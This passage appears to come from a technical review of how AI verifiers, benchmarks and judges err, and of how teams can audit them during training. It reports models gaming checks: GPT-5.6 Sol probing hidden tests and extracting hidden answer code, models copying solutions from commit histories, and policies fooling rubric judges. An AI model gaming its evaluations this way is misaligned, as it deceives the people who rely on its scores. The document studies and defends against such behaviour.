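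That is reassuring about tuning a few settings, but research agents, unlike random search, use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude Opus develop models on eight datasets. In one experiment, the agents saw only whether each new model beat the best so far, a stricter form of the Ladder, and did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In another, a second model compressed an agent's strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fresh agent with that prompt and the training data, but no validation data, largely reproduced the result. A prompt that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation set, which may explain why ordinary development overfits so little.

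Bertran and colleagues gave some of the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. These agents sometimes overfit. At 38 of the 102 points where they had set a new best, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Most of these gaps disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt.

Other setups reveal the answers by accident. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents improved a program for labelling Quran recitations, and the failure report they read after each attempt included the expected labels. In a second study, the researchers removed these labels and scored the finished programs on recordings the agents had never seen. Developers who read failed runs learn more about a benchmark than they could from its score alone, so the Ladder's bound doesn't apply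 to them.

Smaller benchmarks also give weaker guarantees against overfitting. With 5,000 validation examples, at most 50 attempts and one-bit feedback, Bertran and colleagues can guarantee with 95% confidence that the score at the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of its true value. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so it would be about 15 points for a benchmark with 500 tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified. Actual overfitting is probably much smaller, but a 15-point margin is too wide to confirm most claimed improvements.

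In practice, the effects of reusing a validation set and of agents gaming their scores can be hard to separate. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses research agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions in which agents can win medals. In earlier experiments, choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming the scores they report themselves. Choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test set, so the real loss from choosing by validation score must be somewhat smaller.

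Testing on fresh tasks of the same kind can also miss a narrower failure, where a method improves results on one benchmark but not on others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that looked for ways to make a model resist prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. When the agents optimised for one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on one of them. The method may well work on new items from the first benchmark, so testing on those might not reveal the problem. The agents therefore work on as many benchmarks at once as possible by default.

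### A score of 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

After auditing SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to the newer SWE-bench Pro (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-bench Pro has fresh tasks that are longer and more realistic, but it uses the same kind of verifier, because its builders also took tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

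OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

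Most of the faults OpenAI describes lead to false negatives. Tests may require details the task never mentioned, the task may leave out a requirement, or its wording may point towards the wrong behaviour. The exception is tests that check too little and so accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts.

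A model can legitimately score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because a correct solution can still pass a broken test. The best model failed only 144 tasks and about 219 are broken, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones, but its score doesn't show how. A test that requires an unstated function name rejects many correct solutions, but a model may guess the name from the surrounding code and solve the task properly. It may also reproduce the name from its training data. A test that checks too little accepts both complete and incomplete solutions.

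The score still sets limits on the pass rate for the sound tasks, which make up 70% of the benchmark.

| | Eight months earlier | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 23.3% | 80.3% |
| Lowest possible pass rate on sound tasks | 0% | (80.3 − 30) / 70 = 71.9% |
| Highest possible pass rate on sound tasks | 23.3 / 70 = 33.3% | 100% |

The lowest rates assume that as many passes as possible came from broken tasks, and the highest rates assume that as few as possible did. Even in the worst case, the pass rate on sound tasks rose from at most 33.3% to at least 71.9%, so broken tasks can't account for the whole improvement. This conclusion assumes that the audit identified the sound tasks correctly and that models solved them without cheating. The second assumption may not hold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company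 Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The best model's true score is much less certain. If only the tests that check too little accept bad work, and the engineers' figure of 9.4% is right, at least 80.3 − 9.4 = 70.9% of its solutions were correct. If all 144 of its failures were correct solutions that faulty tests rejected, the figure would be 100%. A 5-point lead between two models near the top could come entirely from broken tasks. Wang and colleagues found that removing faulty tasks changed model rankings, whereas tuning on the test set left them almost intact. Verifier error may therefore be a more serious problem than tuning on the test set when choosing between models.

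### One model, three time horizons

The rule for assigning a verdict sometimes matters more than anything else in a measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time.

METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

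| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The estimates are so unstable because there is little data on long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating left several informative long tasks with no data.

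None of the three rules measures ability cleanly. If success means solving the task as intended, a run that passes by cheating is a false positive, so the standard rule is the natural choice. But 11.3 hours is too low if the model could have solved the tasks honestly when it cheated, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

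The rule for scoring cheating also affects which version of an agent a developer keeps when hill-climbing. If cheating counts as success, a change that makes the agent cheat more often on long tasks looks like a huge improvement. Adding more tasks would not correct this unless someone also checked how the agent passed them.

### Improving a verifier by hill-climbing

Verifiers can also be developed repeatedly against one set of human labels. Rosset and colleagues asked whether an AI agent could design their Universal Verifier, which consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. They gave Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, the goal of raising Cohen's kappa on the 140 in-house runs without increasing the false positive rate (FPR).

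In one experiment the agent kept the code but had to write all the prompts from scratch, guided by a list of design principles and without access to earlier versions. A second agent checked that each new version contained no copied test examples. Kappa levelled off at about 0.55, while the human expert had reached about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is nearly 80% of 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual failures, whereas the expert's largest gains came from general rules and structural changes.

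In the other experiment, the agent started from the expert's best version and improved on its kappa. In one of its most useful changes, it edited the code so that the final step, which decides success or failure, received the rubric score the verifier already calculated. If a run earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier then had to name a specific critical problem to fail it.

The size of the real improvement is uncertain, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 even with identical prompts. The models behind the verifier don't give the same answers every time. Rosset and colleagues call the rubric-score change the most effective of all, but kappa was only 0.64 when the agent reran that version unchanged, and the earlier result is described in their log as lucky. The agent then retried a set of edits it had previously undone for lowering kappa, and this time kept them.

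Over three runs of the expert's verifier, kappa had a standard deviation of 0.03, and random variation of this size can look like progress. If an agent tested ten useless edits once each, the best would be expected to score about 0.05 above its true kappa. Rerunning the verifier would expose this kind of luck, but not overfitting to the 140 benchmark runs, which stay the same every time.

The rule about false positives depends on even smaller numbers. The agent undid three versions because their process FPR was 5.88% or 8.82%, which is two or three wrong acceptances among the 34 runs that people had labelled as process failures. There were 59 outcome failures. If an edit tripled the true outcome FPR from 1% to 3%, there would still be about a 47% chance that the verifier accepted at most one of them. The rule is sensible, but with so few failures it will let some harmful edits through and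 block some harmless ones.

Checking the prompts for copied examples prevents only the crudest overfitting, because a rule can be worded generally and still help mainly with these 140 runs. Two thousand lines of prompts can hold far more such rules than the 32 tokens that were enough for Bertran and colleagues' strategies. The agent also read records of individual runs, so its feedback wasn't limited to whether kappa had risen. Hill-climbing also rewards a verifier for reproducing errors in the labels, and testing it on new runs labelled by the same people under the same guidelines would not reveal this.

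The best available check is the separate set of 106 runs, on which the expert's verifier did somewhat worse than on the 140. That drop is compatible with some overfitting, but the tasks, annotators and share of successful runs also differed. Rosset and colleagues used only the original 140 runs for the agent-designed versions, so nobody knows whether the agent's improvement on the expert would hold up elsewhere.

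## Auditing a verifier while optimisation continues

An audit measures a verifier's error rates on the outputs of one version of an agent, but optimisation then replaces that version. In the fifty-round example, the false positive rate (FPR) of an unchanged verifier rose from 6% to 86% in two rounds. An audit done before the first round would have been accurate at the time but badly wrong soon afterwards.

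### How error rates shift with the agent

The clearest measurement of such a shift is in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its FPR was therefore 32% on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 83% on Qwen3-32B's. The comparison covered only problems on which every model had produced a wrong solution, so differences in the problems can't easily explain the gap. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

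Suppose the weaker model fails on 60% of problems and the stronger one on 20%. At those error rates, the verifier would accept wrong solutions from the weaker model on 19% of problems and from the stronger model on 17%. It would accept almost as many wrong solutions from the stronger model even though that model makes a third as many mistakes.

False negatives depend more on the difficulty of the problem. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. When an agent starts to solve harder tasks, a verifier may therefore be most likely to reject the agent's newest successes.

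Zhang found a similar pattern with newer judges and Python programs that had passed weak tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. It rated the correct one higher 89% of the time when a small model had written them, but 62% of the time when it had written them itself. For a second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figure fell from 79% to 64%. Each judge did about as badly on the other's programs, so the stronger models' errors seem to be harder to spot whichever judge reads them. Zhang labels this part of the work exploratory, and the sets of programs also differed in other ways.

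Both studies compared fixed models, not successive versions of one model during training. Their judges also had no answer key, and Gupta and Joshi consider it only a hypothesis that verifiers with a key lose accuracy in the same way.

Direct measurements during training are rarer. Because Egashira and colleagues planted the errors themselves, they could track an FPR as it rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key. In roughly 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct dropped from about 80% to 48%, even though the reward itself went on rising. In Zhang's experiments, however, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed near 15%, so verifier errors don't always become more frequent during training.

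The mix of a verifier's errors may change less during optimisation than their number. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited rubric criteria by cause in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left out, and in 29% the judge accepted a loosely related point. These shares barely changed during training or between a weak judge and a strong one. An early audit could therefore have shown which kinds of error to look for, but not how common they would become.

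### A repeated audit

A team can keep its error rates current by auditing at fixed intervals:

1. Before the run, choose the interval, the number of labels and the result that will stop the run.
2. At each interval, have the current agent attempt tasks afresh and separate the accepted outputs from the rejected ones.
3. Among the accepted outputs, set apart those that look new. These include outputs on tasks where the verifier rejected the previous version, outputs with unusually high scores, and outputs unlike earlier ones in length, language or wording.
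4. Label a random sample from each group, with extra labels for the group that looks new. Hide the verdict and the agent's version from the labellers.
5. Weight each label by the number of outputs it represents, and estimate the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR) separately.

Here is one such audit of 1,000 runs, with invented numbers.

| Group | Runs | Labelled | Wrong verdicts found | Estimated wrong verdicts |
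|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, looks new | 100 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Accepted, other | 600 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Rejected | 300 | 25 | 5 | 60 |

The FPR is 44 / (44 + 240) = 15.5%, and the FNR is 60 / (60 + 656) = 8.4%. The true score is about 71.6%, close to the verifier score of 70%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so a team that tracked only the difference between the scores would see almost nothing wrong.

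Extra labels for unusual outputs make a new fault easier to find but the overall rates less certain. The single failure in the "other" group stands for 24 runs. If the labellers had drawn a success instead, the FPR would have been 7.7%.

### What fifty labels can find

If a fault appears in a share s of accepted outputs, a reviewer who labels a random sample of n of them will see no example of it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. With 50 labels, the reviewer will miss a fault present in 4% of accepted outputs about 13% of the time, and one present in 10% about 0.5% of the time. A single example may look like an isolated mistake, though, and at 4% there is a 40% chance of seeing fewer than two.

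Sampling unusual outputs more heavily improves these odds if the fault tends to look unusual. Suppose 28 of the 700 accepted runs above have the fault, and half of those 28 are in the group that looks new. With the same 50 labels divided as in the table, the chance of missing the fault is about 1%. If none of the 28 look new, that chance rises to 30%, so the other outputs still need a fair share of the labels.

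Now take a fault that starts in one of every 10,000 passes and triples between audits, each with 50 randomly chosen passes.

| Audit | Passes with the fault | Chance that every audit so far missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | over 99% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.81% | 55% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 7 | 7.3% | 0.4% |

A single audit with all 350 labels at the start would miss this fault 97% of the time. Labelling would take about 274 hours either way, at the 47 minutes per label that OSReward needed. Labels for rejected outputs would add to both totals.

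The large first audit is much better at finding faults that are already common. If it finds none, the fault rate is probably below 0.9%, whereas 50 labels that reveal no faults can rule out only rates above about 6%. It makes sense to use more labels on the first audit, which informs the decision whether to train at all, and fewer on each later one.

Repeated audits also take time. At that speed, fifty labels take 39 hours of work. If training continues in the meantime, the result will describe an earlier version of the agent, so the team should save each audited version in case it has to go back to one.

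### When to stop the run

A team that has watched a score rise for weeks will be reluctant to believe a bad audit result, which is a good reason to choose the stopping rule beforehand. The rule also has to allow for repeated testing. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent audits have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem within a single agent run, where a verifier scores every step and a monitor has to decide when to stop the run. Its method accumulates evidence while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the run lasts. The paper doesn't apply the method to training, but the same mathematics applies to a series of audits.

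Suppose a team tolerates wrong outputs in 2% of passes and wants to stop the run if the share reaches 10%. The evidence starts at 1. Each wrong output in a random sample of passes multiplies it by 10/2 = 5, and each correct one multiplies it by 90/98 = 0.918. The team stops the run if the evidence reaches 20. As long as the true share is 2% or less, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1/20, or 5%. Five wrong outputs among 50 bring the evidence to 68, which stops the run. Four bring it only to 12, but three more in the next 50 would raise it to 28.

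Each clean audit multiplies the evidence of a fault by about 0.014, so if a fault appears late, the new evidence has to offset all the earlier clean results. The team can avoid this by starting a new running product at every audit. With ten audits, each product then needs a threshold of 200 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The calculation also requires randomly drawn passes, so the team can't include labels from the oversampled group without adjusting for the oversampling.

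A rising FPR doesn't always mean the agent is getting worse, as Egashira and colleagues found when they alternated a faulty verifier with a correct one. The team should therefore also track the true score, which it can calculate from the same labels. In the example, the true score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so only a drop of roughly 10 points or more between two audits could be distinguished from sampling error.

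### A judge kept out of training

A stronger model can check far more outputs than people can, and developers can keep its grades out of the reward. In one experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B trained on medical questions with rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Qwen3-8B on a separate benchmark. Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's scores fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

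Sonnet makes mistakes too, but constant error rates can't explain the decline. With constant rates, Sonnet's score equals FPR + J × true score, so as long as Youden's J is positive, its score falls only when the true score does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet's error rates might have changed with the policy, but the shift that Zhou and colleagues found, towards accepting more wrong answers, would hide a decline rather than create one. The policy's answers had also become more alike and template-like, which supports the conclusion that they got worse.

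The held-back judge seems more useful here than the paper's proposed remedy, which is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. On science questions, this remedy raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, although that figure is the highest of 30 measurements and probably includes some luck.

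Yang and colleagues used Sonnet only for periodic checks because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A stronger judge is not always worth the extra money. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, filtering the strongest models' solutions with either GPT-4o or a 7-billion-parameter model improved their results by at most about 10 points.

A policy can learn to fool a judge that was kept out of its training. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning models and also fooled the judge that researchers had held back as the reference. Developers can also optimise against a held-back judge without noticing, for example by adjusting the training settings after every run to raise its score. Using the judge once to choose a checkpoint applies little optimisation pressure.

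Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers, and measure how much less likely the policy is to produce those answers without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In four training runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of when the score from a panel of three strong models peaked, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. The method takes little compute and hints at when to stop, but it doesn't identify the errors, and the panel used for comparison also consists of models.

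### Searching for faults and repairing them

Before training starts, developers can look for wrong outputs that the verifier passes. Zhang's sampling from the untrained model predicted fairly well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, but outputs from training revealed wrong programs that passed in 74 more exercises, where the first audit had found none. The first audit included a median of only 14 passing programs for each of these exercises, and finding no wrong programs among 14 is compatible with up to 19% of passing programs being wrong.

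The faults were concentrated enough to make repair worthwhile. Zhang estimates that fixing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives, although some of the errors were in the stronger tests used as the reference. For agents that use tools, Gupta and Joshi report that closing loopholes in the grading reduced successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without lowering the task success rate. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training so that the policy has less to exploit.

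Repairing a verifier fixes only the faults that the search found. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that developers had retrained on outputs the judges had wrongly accepted. The retrained judges held up in later training runs, but a new search still found other outputs that they wrongly accepted. CAISI likewise warns that new models may find new ways to cheat, and recommends reviewing transcripts whenever evaluators test a new model, not just when they adopt a benchmark.

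CAISI also suggests using scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as extra software tests. These work well in a one-off evaluation. But if a hidden test affects the reward during training, the policy learns from the test's results even if it never sees the code, so the test doesn't stay effectively hidden. A test used only for auditing avoids this problem because its results don't affect the reward.

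Every repair creates a new verifier with unmeasured error rates, so the team should rescore stored outputs with it, partly to check that it hasn't started rejecting correct work. Stored outputs also help when somebody discovers a fault late. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, where agents could find solutions in a project's version history. Because the benchmark's maintainers had published the agents' logs, outsiders could assess how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

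Models can help people decide which logs to read. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests an agent that reads training logs to find when a policy began to exploit its judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the agent flagged all six runs in which the policy had done so. However, the researchers had planted the judges' biases, and natural faults may be harder to see in the logs. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models looking for cheating in code scored no higher than 0.4 out of 1 on cheats that depended on what the code meant.

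### Outputs that persuade the labellers

The repeated audit relies on people to recognise wrong outputs, and optimisation may make this harder. A judge that has learned from human preferences probably shares some human weaknesses, so a policy that learns to satisfy it may also learn to produce wrong outputs that look right to people. Plausible-looking runs misled a Browserbase annotator even without such training.

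An audit could hide a growing problem if labellers miss more errors as outputs become more convincing. Suppose 10% of passes are wrong at the first audit and labellers miss 5% of those, so they report 9.5%. Later, 16% of passes are wrong, but labellers miss 40% of those. They report 9.6%, so the audit shows almost no change.

Auditors can estimate how many failures labellers miss by planting known ones. They take correct outputs from the current agent, change one decisive detail in each and mix them into the batch. If labellers catch 12 of 20, they miss about 40%, and dividing the reported 9.6% by 0.6 recovers the true 16%. Twenty planted failures give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, and it is probably too high, since the agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot than those an auditor invents. Adding a few outputs from earlier audits would also show whether the labellers'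 standards have drifted.

Evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as a phone call to the restaurant, is better protection. Using audit labels to retrain the verifier is also risky, because the policy is then optimised partly for any mistakes the labellers made.

### What a training study should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items for studies that train against a verifier. The main ones are:

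- the verifier's version and settings, and separately those of the grader used for the final evaluation,
- how often it errs in each direction, or J with its uncertainty, measured on what the policy itself produces when training begins and again when it ends,
- the results of deliberate attempts to fool it, if it is a model,
- a more trustworthy score alongside the training reward,
- the best and the final checkpoint, and the variation between runs,
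- results for more than one family of models,
- checked reference labels, and published verdicts and code.

Four studies that followed errors during training meet some of these.

| Study | Errors measured on the policy's own outputs | Score alongside the reward | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Error rates throughout, for planted errors | Exact check | Qwen, OLMo |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Both kinds before training, then the wrong share of newly credited criteria | Panel of three models | Qwen |
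| Yang and colleagues | Share of criteria wrongly credited, throughout | One stronger model | Qwen |
| Zhang | Share of rewarded programs that failed stronger tests, throughout | About 105 tests per exercise | Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama |

Only Egashira and colleagues come close to meeting the item on error rates, which was possible because a program can check arithmetic exactly. Zhang comes closest on most of the other items, with five runs per condition in the main experiment, an audit of every rewarded false positive, and published code and data. The whole field is weak on model variety. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

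The differences in denominators matter. The J of 0.83 for the weak medical judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues came from a reported FPR of 10.3% and FNR of 6.8%. But those two figures and the judge's 82.9% agreement with the panel add up to exactly 100%, so they must be shares of all criteria. If a share f of the criteria was unmet,

J = 1 − 0.103 / f − 0.068 / (1 − f),

which is at most 0.66 for any value of f. The judge was considerably worse at the start of training than its published error rates suggest.

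Measuring only at the start and end would also miss a peak in between, such as the one that Yang and colleagues found.
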